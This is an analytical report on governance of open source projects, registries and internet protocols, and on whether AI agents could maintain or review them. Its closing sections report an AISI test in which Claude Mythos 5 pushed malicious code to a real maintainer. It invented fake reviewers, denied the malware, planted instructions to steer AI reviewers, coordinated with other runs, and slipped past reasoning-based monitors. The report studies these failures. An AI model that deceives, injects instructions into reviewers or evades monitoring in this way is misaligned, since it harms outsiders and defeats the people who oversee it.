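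WP Engine sued, and on 10 December 2024 a federal court in California issued a preliminary injunction ordering Mullenweg and Automattic to restore the company's access and return the plugin's listing. The case continued, and Automattic filed counterclaims over the trademark in October 2025. The injunction came about eleven weeks after the first block, which is fast for a court but slow for someone whose website needs a security update. WP Engine could also afford a major lawsuit, which most plugin authors could not.

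### When a fork disciplines those in charge

A fork can put pressure on a project's leaders if enough users are able to follow it. In December 2014, several leading contributors to Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, started a fork called io.js because they were unhappy with slow releases and with one company, Joyent, controlling the project. The fork had an open technical committee and released new versions quickly. In 2015 the two projects merged under a new foundation with a similar committee. Node.js needed the contributors who had left, and users could switch to io.js with few changes because it ran most existing programs and used the same package registry, npm.

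Valkey, a fork of the database Redis, worked instead because the pressure came from large companies that could bring users with them, much as browser makers could have done at the W3C. In March 2024 Redis replaced its open source licence with more restrictive ones. Within about a week the Linux Foundation announced Valkey with the support of AWS, Google Cloud and Oracle, which could offer it to their own customers. Redis added an open source licence again in May 2025.

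A registry is harder to fork because it mainly provides agreement about who owns each name. The removed RubyGems maintainers set up gem.coop, a rival server that mirrors every gem on RubyGems.org in real time. Developers can switch to it by changing one line in a file. But the mirror still copies those gems from RubyGems.org, which continues to decide who may publish under each existing name. If both servers assigned names independently, the same name could refer to two different programs, and an attacker could exploit the confusion. For new gems, gem.coop sensibly avoids this by giving each publisher a separate space with its own address.

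A protocol has a similar problem, because its value depends on who else uses it. Suppose an operator's agents can reach 1,000 tools through MCP, a fork makes each tool 20% more useful, and each tool supports only one version. The operator gains by switching once at least 455 tools have moved to the fork, since those are worth as much as 546 MCP tools (1.2 × 455) and only 545 remain on MCP. Until then, even an operator who prefers the fork does better by staying. If tools can easily support both versions, the first to adopt the fork gives up nothing.

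Agents might help most with that last condition. They could write and maintain the adapters that let a tool work with both MCP and its fork, which would make a threat to leave MCP more credible. They could also keep a fork's code up to date with much less volunteer work than io.js required. But the fork would still lack the original's name and the registry account from which users' machines already take updates.

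Easy copying may even make an established project's name more valuable. If anyone can produce 50 working forks of an encryption library in a day, a hospital has no practical way to tell which ones are safe, so it will probably stay with the one it knows. Reputation takes time to build, but patience alone doesn't prove good faith. The attacker behind the 2024 xz backdoor spent years earning a maintainer's trust.

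## Who can overrule the bodies that run internet names and numbers?

The maintainers who lost control of RubyGems could at least set up a mirror of its registry. A rival copy of the internet's name and address records would be far less useful, because those records work only if everyone relies on the same ones. A rival copy therefore puts little pressure on the bodies that keep the records, so it matters more who else can intervene.

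### Why there is only one record

The domain name system starts from a small file called the root zone. It lists every top-level domain, such as .org or .uk, and the servers that hold the records for it. To find a charity's website, a browser relies on a server that uses the root zone to locate the .org servers, which point to the charity's own servers. If two root zones named different operators for .org, the same web address could take one donor to the charity and another to an impostor. Conflicting records of who holds an IP address would misdirect traffic in the same way.

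The root zone is public, so anyone can copy it, and alternative roots have existed since the 1990s. Few people use them, because a name that exists only in an alternative root doesn't work for people who don't use that root. A hospital can run its own fork of a software library whatever other users do, but it can't keep using an internet address that other network operators treat as someone else's.

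### From Jon Postel to ICANN

Jon Postel, a computer scientist, was in charge of these records for more than two decades, mostly at the University of Southern California. He began keeping lists of the early network's numbers in the 1970s, with US government funding, and later oversaw addresses and the root zone too. Engineers trusted his judgement, but nobody had elected him and they had no procedure for removing him.

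In January 1998, Postel asked the operators of eight root servers, the machines that distribute the root zone, to copy it from his institute instead of from Network Solutions, a government contractor. The operators agreed, and users noticed nothing because the two copies were identical. Ira Magaziner, an adviser to President Clinton, demanded that Postel undo the change. Postel did so within about a week and called the change a test. The episode showed that the server operators decided which copy was authoritative by choosing which one to use, and that the US government would intervene.

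ICANN, founded in California that September, took over Postel's work under agreements with the US Commerce Department. The department approved every change to the root zone and could give the work to another organisation. It came close to doing so in March 2012, when it announced that no bid for the next contract met its requirements. ICANN had to bid again and won the contract in July.

Other governments disliked one country having this power. In 2014 the department offered to give it up if the internet community designed a replacement that no government or intergovernmental body would lead. The contract expired on 1 October 2016.

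### The Empowered Community

The replacement is the Empowered Community, a legal association that can enforce its rights against ICANN in California's courts. Its five members are all groups within ICANN. Three represent the address registries, country-code domains such as .uk, and generic domains such as .org. The other two are advisory committees for governments and for ordinary internet users.

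| Decision | Groups that must support it |
|---|---|
| Reject a budget or a strategic plan | 4 of 5 |
| Reject an ordinary change to the bylaws | 3 of 5 |
| Approve a change to the fundamental bylaws | 3 of 5 |
| Remove a director whom ICANN's nominating committee chose | 3 of 5 |
| Remove the whole board | 4 of 5 |

(In each case, the decision fails if more than one group objects. A group that chose a director itself can start that director's removal and decide it by a three-quarters vote.)

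Suppose ICANN's board adopts a budget that the country-code operators consider reckless. Their group has 21 days to accept a petition against it and another seven to find a second group that agrees. A public forum takes place within the next 21 days, and the five groups then have 21 more to decide, so the whole process can take 70 days. If four of the five support rejection, ICANN runs on a caretaker budget until the board produces a new one.

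The Commerce Department used to be able to replace ICANN by rebidding its contract. The Empowered Community's powers are mostly limited to blocking ICANN's decisions and changing its directors. Separate provisions allow the technical work to move elsewhere. For instance, the address registries can end their contract with ICANN, and a special review can recommend a new operator for the root zone work. These routes are slower than rebidding and require several groups to agree. The people affected also have only an indirect say. A charity with a .org name, for example, would have to work through one of the many interests inside the generic domains group or through the users' committee.

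### The attempted sale of .org

The arrangement faced a major test in November 2019, when the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the IETF, agreed to sell the .org registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. The society's subsidiary, Public Interest Registry, ran .org, which had roughly ten million names, many of them belonging to charities and campaign groups.

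ICANN had removed the limit on .org prices less than five months earlier. The old contract had let the registry raise its wholesale price, then about $10 a year, by at most 10% annually. More than 3,000 people and organisations commented on the plan, and nearly all opposed it. ICANN went ahead, and an independent review panel later found that it had broken its own bylaws in how it made the decision.

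The Internet Society argued that an endowment from the sale would give it a steadier income than one registry could. Critics feared that an owner seeking profit might raise prices or take down sites under pressure from governments or companies. They also pointed out that the deal would leave the registry with $360 million of debt. Ethos offered to limit price rises to an average of 10% a year for eight years and to create a council with a veto over some policies. Prices could still more than double over those eight years (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14), and there would be no limit afterward.

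The registry's contract required ICANN's consent to a change of control. The Empowered Community had no direct vote, because a sale by another organisation isn't among the decisions it can reject. ICANN questioned the parties for months and repeatedly postponed its decision. On 15 April 2020, California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, who supervised the state's charities, urged ICANN to refuse. In his letter, he cited the debt and the lack of information about who was behind Ethos, and warned that his office would take whatever action was necessary. ICANN refused its consent on 30 April, citing the debt and the change from a non-profit to an owner with investors to satisfy.

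Both the consent clause and Becerra's letter contributed to ICANN's refusal. Becerra could not veto the sale, so without the clause his letter might have led only to a long lawsuit. However, ICANN's internal process had recently removed the price limit despite almost unanimous opposition, and ICANN refused the sale 15 days after a warning from Becerra, who could take it to court. ICANN might have refused anyway, but the timing suggests that the outside pressure mattered. Although the US government had given up its special role less than four years earlier, a state official still had considerable influence because ICANN is a Californian non-profit.

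### How AFRINIC lost its board

In Africa, a national court had authority over the internet address registry, and its power to stop the registry from acting became part of the problem. AFRINIC, which ICANN recognised in 2005 as the registry for Africa and the Indian Ocean, is legally a private company in Mauritius. Barhoumi, Yara and colleagues (2026) point out in *AfriNIC* that the company has no international immunity, so a Mauritian court can freeze its money or halt its elections as it could with any other local company.

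From 2013, AFRINIC issued four blocks of IPv4 addresses to Cloud Innovation, a Seychelles company run by the Chinese entrepreneur Lu Heng. CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa's Internet Registry* puts the total at 6,291,456 addresses. IPv4 addresses are the older kind, and are scarce enough that companies buy and lease them. At an assumed price of $20 each, the blocks would be worth about $126 million.

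In 2021 AFRINIC accused Cloud Innovation of breaking its service agreement and tried to take back the company's IP addresses. Cloud Innovation got a court order to stop it, and that July had AFRINIC's bank accounts frozen. AFRINIC's *Court Cases* lists at least 31 cases up to the end of 2021, although Cloud Innovation didn't bring all of them. From 2022 AFRINIC had no working board.

In September 2023 the Supreme Court of Mauritius ordered elections at AFRINIC and appointed a receiver to take charge of it. AFRINIC appealed. According to the NRO, the coordinating body for the five regional registries, the court restored the order in October 2024 and gave the receiver two months to organise the vote. The election took place in June 2025 under a new receiver, Gowtamsingh Dabee.

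### The elections of 2025

AFRINIC's rules let a member who votes in person carry proxies for at most five others. The June election also allowed powers of attorney, documents that authorise one person to act for another, and ICANN (2025) complained that there was no limit on how many one person could use. ISPA (2025), South Africa's association of internet providers, reported that people arrived on the day with more than 800 powers of attorney, while AFRINIC had fewer than 2,400 members. Carrying that many ordinary proxies would have taken at least 160 people.

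One member's representative came to vote and learned that someone had already voted on the member's behalf, using a power of attorney that the member had never given. The chair of the nominations committee suspended the election that afternoon, and Dabee annulled it two days later. He explained in an AFRINIC notice that he could not say how widespread the irregularities were while the police were still investigating.

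BTW Media, an outlet that ICANN understands Lu to fund, objected that Dabee, the receiver, had thrown out legitimate ballots over a single unverified proxy. Many members had obtained notarised documents to vote online and lost their votes through no fault of their own. But people had brought powers of attorney for more than a third of the members, and nobody had properly checked them, so the result would have had little authority whoever won. ICANN complained that Dabee never published a full account of what went wrong, and that complaint is harder to answer.

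ISPA's *AFRINIC Crisis Update for Stakeholders* (2025) describes the plan for the repeat election. All voting would be online, without proxies or powers of attorney. Each member would name one voter, and AFRINIC would notify all of that member's registered contacts, any of whom could object. AFRINIC would then publish the list of voters so that members could check who was registered to vote for them. The members elected a board in September, with a turnout that AFRINIC calls unprecedentedly high.

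### Two accounts of the dispute

AFRINIC told its members in March 2026 that Cloud Innovation had waged "legal warfare" since AFRINIC tried to enforce its agreement, and that this had cost millions of dollars that could have paid for lower fees or training. It also accused the company of trying to stop it from issuing addresses to anyone. ICANN supports AFRINIC's main principle that addresses are a public resource for networks that need them and do not belong to the registry or any member.

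Lu, however, argues in *IP for Africa, Not Africa for AFRINIC* that registries should keep accurate records without controlling who owns addresses, where they are used or how anyone profits from them. Cloud Innovation also presents itself as a member defending its rights under company law, such as the right to vote on the accounts and the auditors. In July 2025 it asked the court to wind up AFRINIC, arguing that after the failed election only a supervised liquidation could protect the networks that depend on the registry.

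Independent evidence doesn't entirely favour either side. CircleID's *More Than 80% of AfriNIC Addresses Detected Outside Africa* links Cloud Innovation to 81% of the AFRINIC addresses detected outside the continent. That fits AFRINIC's complaint, but whether the company broke its contract depends on what it agreed to. The Internet Governance Project's *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius Resolved AfriNIC's Governance Turmoil?* (2025) blames Lu's lawsuits for paralysing the registry, but also describes a long history of corruption inside AFRINIC.

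It also criticises ICANN. Just before the June election, ICANN asked the court to replace the nominations committee, whose members it suspected of ties to Cloud Innovation. The judge ruled that ICANN had no standing and was not "acting reasonably and responsibly", because its request would delay AFRINIC in getting the board it needed. ICANN had recognised AFRINIC twenty years earlier, but that gave ICANN little power in a Mauritian court.

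The government of Mauritius had more success. In July 2025 the prime minister made AFRINIC a "declared company", which protects it from being wound up while an inspector investigates. In May 2026 the court allowed ICANN to join the winding-up case, according to AFRINIC (2026). An unnamed judge told CircleID that the petition would return to court in February 2027, but no published order confirms the date.

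AFRINIC now has an elected board but is still under a receiver. In August the board needed the receiver's consent to appoint Mike Silber as chief executive from January 2027. Domain Brief's *AFRINIC bekommt zum Januar wieder einen Geschäftsführer* (2026) takes this as a sign that the registry is still far from normal. In October the government's company registrar listed Cloud Innovation as a member of AFRINIC, and the receiver demanded that the entry be removed. *Cloud Innovation says Mauritius register lists it as AFRINIC member* (Williams, 2026) reports that each side in the dispute relies on court orders from June 2025.

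AFRINIC has kept serving networks throughout, and the receiver has approved new address allocations. So far, the damage has been to AFRINIC's finances and its ability to govern itself.

### New rules for replacing a registry

When the crisis began, nobody had a procedure for replacing a failed registry. Domain Brief's *Erstmals soll geregelt werden, wie ein RIR seine Anerkennung verliert* explains that the 2001 rules set out ten criteria for recognising a registry but no way to withdraw recognition. The new draft, ASO AC's *Governance Document for the Recognition, Operation, and Derecognition of Regional Internet Registries*, adds one. ICANN could derecognise a registry only if at least two thirds of the other registries (three of the four) supported it. The registry would first get a plan and a reasonable time to fix its problems.

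In an emergency, the draft would let a temporary operator take over some or all of a registry's services for up to 90 days at a time. The registry could request this, or ICANN and two thirds of the other registries could impose it. An earlier version required the other registries to be unanimous. To make a takeover possible, each registry would have to share its records and systems with the temporary operator regularly. This addresses a real weakness, since ICANN asked AFRINIC about the state of its backups in June 2025 and still had no answer three weeks later.

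The draft also requires each registry to prevent any person or group of connected companies from gaining effective control of it. Members could request a compliance review with the support of 15% of the membership or 1,000 members, whichever is fewer. A proposal to derecognise the registry would need 25% or 2,000, again whichever is fewer. At AFRINIC, which has about 2,400 members, that means about 360 and 600. Someone with 800 valid powers of attorney could therefore start either process, unless the registry's own rules limited their use, but couldn't complete it without the agreement of ICANN and three other registries.

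National courts would keep their power over the registries. The draft requires each registry to be incorporated and have its headquarters in its own region, so it will always be subject to some country's law. If a court ordered AFRINIC to keep its records while ICANN told it to hand them over, its managers would probably obey the court. The rules were still a draft in September 2026, when the NRO published an explanation of the changes, and no one has tested them on a real failure.

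### What an agent collective would need

No agent collective keeps a record of this kind today. Suppose the five organisations in the library case also ran the registry that determines who may publish under each package name, and their agents decided every dispute. If the agents wrongly transferred the pump maker's name to another company, a fork wouldn't help the pump maker, because hospitals' computers would still look the name up in the original registry.

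A body outside the five organisations would need the power to correct the record and, if the agents kept making such mistakes, transfer the registry to a new operator. A veto alone would leave the error in the record. A legally enforceable contract should give the outside body these powers before anything goes wrong, because ICANN found in Mauritius that recognising a registry did not give it the right to intervene. The body shouldn't depend on the five organisations for appointments or funding, because it would then be likely to share their interests.

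The registry would also need an emergency operator with a recent copy of the record and the keys to publish changes. Agents make a takeover harder because they work quickly. If they made 2,000 changes a day and the last copy was a week old, the new operator would have to reconstruct 14,000 changes while users waited. People, or agents running on a different developer's model, would be safer replacements, since a fault in the original model could otherwise continue under the new operator. A time limit like the draft's 90 days would make it harder for the emergency operator to stay permanently, although the draft does not limit the number of renewals.

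Elections would need protection from proxies cast in bulk, even when every proxy is genuine. In a registry with 2,400 members, for example, 800 might let the same AI service vote for them because they have no time to study the candidates. If 600 others voted, the company behind the service would control 57% of the ballots. A limit of five proxies per agent would not prevent this, because the company could run 160 agents. The limit would have to apply to the company and any others connected to it as a group.

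AFRINIC's safeguard of notifying every contact would also need to change, because it depends on a person at the member organisation reading the message and objecting. An agent that claims the right to vote and also handles the member's email could approve its own authority, so the registry would have to confirm the appointment with a named person through a channel the agent can't use.

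## Why do agreed improvements take decades, and would agents speed them up?

Engineers often agree on an improvement to the internet many years before most networks adopt it. The IETF standardised IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, in 1998, and in 2026 only about half of internet users have it. Voluntary adoption lets people refuse a bad standard, but it also slows good ones, because a new protocol is of little use until others have it.

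### A simple model of adoption

Suppose a network can adopt a new protocol at a cost c. Its gain is b × x, where x is the share of networks that have already adopted the protocol and b is the gain if everyone has. Adoption pays only if the gain exceeds the cost:

b × x > c, or x > c/b

With b = 10 and c = 6, a network gains from adopting only once more than 60% of networks have adopted. If they all adopted, each would be better off by 4 (10 − 6). But x starts at zero, so the first network to adopt would lose 6, and every network waits even though they all want the same result.

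Now suppose agents do most of the migration work and cut the cost to 2. The threshold falls from 60% to 20%. The first network to migrate still bears a cost of 2 and gets no benefit, so adoption can stay at zero even at the lower cost. But fewer networks have to move together. A few large companies might account for 20% of the total, while reaching 60% would take a much broader alliance.

Some improvements also bring a gain, a, that doesn't depend on whether others adopt them. A network then benefits from adopting when a + b × x > c. If a is 3, the first network will refuse at a cost of 6 but accept at a cost of 2, and each network after it has more reason to adopt. Lowering the cost of migration can therefore be enough to start adoption, but only if the first adopter benefits before others join.

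### IPv6

By 1990 it was clear that the internet would run short of addresses. APNIC's *How we measure* (2025) reports that one important pool was on course to run out in 1994. IPv6 has far more addresses than the older IPv4, but the two can't communicate directly, so a company that adopts IPv6 usually has to keep running IPv4 to reach everyone who hasn't switched. Established providers have stretched their IPv4 addresses by having many customers share each one.

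In April 2026, Google measured half of its users reaching it over IPv6 for the first time. APNIC's estimate was 42%. *Google hits 50% IPv6* (APNIC, 2026) attributes the gap mainly to weighting, since APNIC adjusts its results for the number of internet users in each economy. The share of traffic may be much lower. In *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, Bush (2026) objected that Google's figure reflects people watching YouTube, and that IPv6 was only about 10% of traffic at a large exchange in Seattle. But exchange figures are also biased, as Jordi Palet pointed out in a comment on APNIC's post. Big content companies keep copies of videos inside providers' networks, so a video that thousands of people watch may cross an exchange only once.

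The model explains why IPv6 started slowly, but it also predicts that adoption will accelerate sharply after the threshold, which hasn't happened. Another commenter, Paul L, found that both sets of figures have followed a nearly straight line since 2018, rising about ten percentage points every three years. At that pace, it would take another 15 years for the other half of Google's users to move to IPv6.

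The likely reason is that networks have different thresholds. Older providers had already paid for IPv4 equipment and wanted to get full value from it. For newer ones, such as Reliance Jio in India, building mainly on IPv6 was cheaper from the start, so they had a reason to adopt it whatever others did.

### Route security

Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce to one another which addresses they can reach. A network that announces someone else's addresses, by mistake or on purpose, can draw in traffic meant for those addresses. Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) helps prevent this in two steps, neither of which achieves much without the other. The holder of the addresses publishes a signed record of which network may announce them, and other networks reject announcements that conflict with the record.

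Signed records covered most IPv4 routes for the first time in May 2024, according to NANOG's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (2024). APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reports that 60.3% of routes were valid in early 2026, up about six percentage points from a year earlier, while 37.7% had no record and 2% conflicted with one. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* cites a figure of 67.4% in late June from the network operator Hurricane Electric, though the two figures may not be directly comparable.

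Checking has needed fewer participants because the largest networks carry so much of the traffic. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that conflicting routes now rarely spread to more than a third of the internet because so many major networks reject them. An address holder who signs today therefore gets some protection immediately.

The first step can happen quickly. Between April and July 2026, the share of China's routes with signed records rose from 4% to 81%, as the national registry published records for the country's main internet providers. A single record for China Mobile's backbone grew from 69 entries to 19,975. Kentik calls the scale unprecedented and doesn't mention AI agents. The rise was so fast because one registry could act for a few enormous companies. Moving quickly also has risks. When North Korea introduced a record for its four routes, a mistake in it took the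 whole country offline.

Networks can use these records to check where a route starts, but not the path that traffic takes. A newer kind of record helps to check the path, but APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) found one for about 0.5% of networks. Much of the wait for adoption is therefore starting again.

### The 1983 switch and the spread of HTTPS

The US Defense Department paid for ARPANET and could order it to switch to TCP/IP without waiting for users to coordinate. The switch came on 1 January 1983, less than 16 months after the specifications appeared. In the model's terms, x went to 100% on a single day and staying on the old protocol was worth nothing. No one has that authority over today's internet, and anyone who did could also impose a bad protocol.

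HTTPS, the encrypted form of the protocol that carries web pages, spread without any single authority in charge. It became a standard in 2000, yet in 2017 half of the most popular websites still used the unencrypted form by default. Website owners could switch without waiting for one another, because browsers had long supported HTTPS. But switching required a certificate, which cost money and was notoriously hard to set up, and much of the benefit went to visitors rather than owners.

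Bucknall and colleagues credit three changes with ending the delay. Let's Encrypt made certificates free and easy to install, which lowered c. Browsers began to warn people about unencrypted sites, which gave owners a reason of their own to switch, the a in the model. The US government also required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. These changes came close together, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed. Agents could lower c for other protocols, roughly as Let's Encrypt did for HTTPS, but somebody would still have to supply the warnings and mandates.

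### Old versions of MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is two years old and already has this problem. An agent's software often has to register with a tool's server before it can log in. MCP originally recommended letting any program register itself automatically, but many server developers lacked the expertise to implement this safely.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found flaws related to this method in 96.6% of the 119 servers tested. These were the servers, out of 7,973 live ones, that offered the method and allowed a full test. Strict company access controls ruled out 316 others, which may be better protected, so the figure doesn't describe MCP servers in general.

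In November 2025, MCP's maintainers began recommending another method but kept the old one as a fallback so that existing software would still work. In July 2026 they formally deprecated the old method, meaning developers should stop using it. It still works, and Model Context Protocol (2026) says only that it will be removed in "a future version". Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that MCP previously had no formal policy for removing features, and that deprecated ones will now stay for at least twelve months. The old method could therefore be removed in July 2027 at the earliest, but there is no deadline for removing it. SSL version 2 remained in use for years after a similarly open-ended warning.

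MCP's login rules have changed in every version since launch. Dhamsania (2026) argues in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that a server from MCP's first year probably relies on assumptions the protocol has since abandoned.

The July release also changed how a program and a server begin to communicate, which makes it easier to run a busy service on many machines. The Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP* describes cloud companies and toolmakers announcing support within days, and calls this "unusually fast" for an open standard. Most servers have been slower. For *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sent test requests to the same 1,000 listings from the official registry in October and November. Among the servers whose version they could identify, 80% supported only the old version in October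 and 73% in November. Part of the drop came from old servers that had stopped responding.

Of the 422 old-version servers that the researchers could check both times, 27 appeared to have added the new version, 16 of them under one web domain. But most of the 27 had blocked the test for the new version in October, so they may have supported it already. Excluding all servers that blocked the test leaves 386, of which 10 (2.6%) added the new version in a month. At that rate, it would take more than two years for half of the remaining servers to add it, though one month is too short for a reliable forecast.

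The people who run these servers build tools for AI agents, so many of them could presumably have had an agent do the upgrade. Easy migration wasn't enough to make them upgrade quickly, probably because they had little reason to hurry. Programs have to support the old version to reach most servers, and Wang and colleagues recommend that they keep doing so. That is sensible for each program, but it also means that server operators lose little by waiting. The new design helps large services most and may make little difference to a small server on a single machine.

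### Who should fix a weakness in the protocol

In April 2026, the security company Ox Security publicised a weakness in how MCP's official software kits start a tool on the user's machine. Someone who can tamper with the settings may be able to make the machine run harmful commands. Ox estimated that up to 200,000 installations could be vulnerable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads*. Ox reported that Anthropic considered the behaviour intentional and declined to change the protocol, arguing that developers who use the kits are responsible for checking what they run.

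Anthropic's position has some logic, because anyone who starts a program is already trusting it. Model Context Protocol summarises the project's security policy as making clear that running tools this way doesn't isolate them from the rest of the machine. Ox replied that developers have a poor security record and that everyone who builds on the kits inherits the problem. Ox had to send more than 30 reports to help individual projects fix their software.

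One proposed fix would have allowed programs to start only verified tools. Bucknall and colleagues point out that existing tools of this kind would have stopped starting properly until their authors published the information needed to verify them and other developers updated their programs to check it. Such a fix takes more work as the number of tools grows. Without it, each developer decides whether to add protection, and users bear the risk if the developer doesn't. Agents could easily prepare the information for thousands of tools, which would make compatibility a weaker reason to leave the protocol unchanged.

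### Shared code that nobody pays for

Some improvements don't happen because no one pays for them. In 2014 the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL let attackers read private data from the memory of servers across the web. The project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. In 2021 a flaw in Log4j, a logging library maintained by a few volunteers, let attackers take over systems at companies around the world. Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers to look after their projects, surveyed more than 400 maintainers in 2024 and found that 60% were unpaid.

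Suppose a bug would cost each of 1,000 companies $10,000, and a review that would find it costs $100,000. Together the companies would save $10 million, but no single company would save enough to cover the review. The adoption model doesn't fit this case, because a company gets the safer code whether or not it contributes, and paying doesn't become more attractive as others join in.

If agents cut the cost of the review to $8,000, any one of the companies would gain by paying for it. An unpaid maintainer would still have to check the findings, and the many worthless security reports sent to curl show how much work that can be. Companies that save money by using agents could use some of it to pay for the maintainer's time.

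### How much agents lower the cost

The best evidence on migration costs comes from inside large companies. *SDAD* (2026) summarises a year-long study at Google, in which three developers completed 595 code changes across 39 migrations. An LLM wrote about three quarters of the changes, and participants reported that migrations took about half as long as before. In the model, halving the cost from 6 to 3 lowers the threshold from 60% to 30%. The study predates the agents of late 2026, which could plausibly cut the cost to 2.

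Writing the code is only part of the work. *Hybrid LLM-Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (2026) describes a system that produced changes much faster than the teams that owned the code could handle them. Both companies were changing their own code, so they didn't have to persuade thousands of independent organisations to make the same change.

Agents could test compatibility on a scale that people can't, such as by running a new version of a library against every public program that uses it. But Bloomberg's engineers found that source code doesn't show which parts are in use or which versions are installed where. In the invented library case, even a perfect test of public code could miss the pumps, because their software is probably not public. The agents could also count the connections still using the old protocol, which would show that someone depended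 on it but wouldn't identify patients among those affected.

Agents might also help with the problem of who adopts first. Each operator could authorise its agent to adopt a protocol once operators representing, say, 25% of the network had promised to do the same. If the protocol becomes worth adopting at 20%, nobody would have to adopt at a loss. The idea is untested and would work only if operators kept their promises.

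### People with old devices

Agents lower the cost of migrating only where they can change the software. A hospital usually can't rewrite the software in an infusion pump, so it has to wait for an update from the manufacturer or buy a new pump. Suppose migrating costs 2 for 80% of networks and 50 for the other 20%, which have old devices. If no network can gain more than 10 by migrating, the networks with old devices won't migrate, however many others do.

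If the 80% support both versions of the protocol, the old devices can still connect to everyone. If the 80% drop the old version, the old devices can connect only to one another, and the value of a connection falls from 10 to 2 (10 × 0.2). All 27 of the MCP servers that added the new version also kept the old one, but the agents in the library case removed the old version.

Slow adoption has protected people like the hospital's staff by giving old equipment time to wear out while others migrated. Agents and automatic updates could take that time away. MCP's twelve-month notice period may be generous for a web service, but a hospital whose pumps last ten years will replace only about a tenth of them in a year.

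Supporting the old protocol everywhere would also be a bad answer, because attackers can exploit its weaknesses for as long as servers accept it. The hospital could instead install a small, separate server that accepts the old protocol only from the pumps and passes their readings on over the new one. An agent could write much of the software, but the hospital would need enough warning to test it before the release. The five organisations would save maintenance work by dropping the old version, so it would be fair for them to pay for the server.

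## Can agents be trusted to check one another?

When changes reach users faster, reviewers have less time to catch a bad one. It took about five weeks for someone to find the backdoor in xz, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. In February 2024, one of the project's two maintainers, who used the name Jia Tan, released a version with hidden code that would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on other people's servers. At the end of March, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than expected, and traced the delay to xz. By then the new version was in test releases of several Linux distributions, but it had hardly reached ordinary servers.

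Jia Tan had started sending changes to xz in late 2021. Lasse Collin, the original maintainer, ran the project as an unpaid hobby. In the spring of 2022, people using the names Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained on its mailing list about slow progress and urged Collin to bring in another maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and mentioned that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Kumar and Ens left almost no other trace online, so they were probably fake identities created to help the attacker. Nobody has publicly established who was behind any of the three names.

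Much of what Jia Tan did in those two years was useful, which is why the deception worked. A record of good changes shows that a contributor is competent. Maintainers also tend to treat it as a sign of good faith, since few people would fix bugs for two years in order to do harm later. That inference is much weaker for agents, because one operator could have them fix bugs in 500 projects at once and wait. The operator can also change an agent's instructions or model overnight, while the account keeps its history. The record still helps somewhat to predict how the same setup will handle the same kind of task, which is roughly how the Vercel team uses it.

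### Fake reviewers in a UK government test

In July 2026 an AI agent tried, within hours, to get malicious code into a real project without being told to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well agents could break into a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the test with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such acts, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted this way in nine of its 43 runs.

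The conditions were unusually permissive. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and it had not told them to leave outsiders alone. A mistake in some of the instructions also made the task look impossible within the rules, though agents overstepped in some runs where the instructions were correct. Given these conditions, 10 in 122 can't be assumed to be the rate for ordinary coding agents.

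In the worst run, Mythos 5 mistook an unrelated open source project for part of the exercise. It submitted a pull request containing malicious code and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. A member of the public examined the code in an isolated environment and warned that it was malware. The agent denied this from its first account. It then used a second account, posing as another developer, to vouch for the code, and thanked that account from the first for "the independent verification", according to the technical report that Willison (2026) quotes. The maintainer refused the change. AISI found no resulting harm, but it judged that several cases had come close and that avoiding harm had depended on people being vigilant.

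An AI reviewer might have been easier to fool. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in five of the other eight Mythos 5 runs Anthropic examined, the model expected an AI to review its code and tried to plant instructions that would steer the review. A human reader would find such instructions odd, but five reviewing agents running on the same model might all follow them.

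The agents also helped one another, although each run was separate. One left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with directions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used these. Nobody had given the agents a shared channel, so an operator who read only one agent's log would have missed part of what happened.

### Better judges than workers

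AISI later tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Four other models did so in 0.3% to 8% of runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it correctly reasoned that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

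Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks improved training may have helped, but Järviniemi and colleagues can't rule out that the newer models recognised the test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment in only 2% of runs, while the newer models did so much more often. A project that picks its reviewing agent by such scores could therefore choose the one best at recognising tests.

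The investigation also found a gap between how models judge an action and what they do. In simulated replays of the original incident, Mythos 5 kept attacking even as the researchers added more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When they stopped and asked it directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they gave that answer, although for some of them the gap depended on the wording of the question.

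This partly supports using agents as reviewers, since a copy of a model that isn't trying to finish a task may judge it better than the copy that is. But their judgment depends on what they read. In September, Anthropic assessed four other incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. One kind of AI monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5, because the reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. Monitors that watched for dangerous actions and blocked them caught the behaviour reliably.

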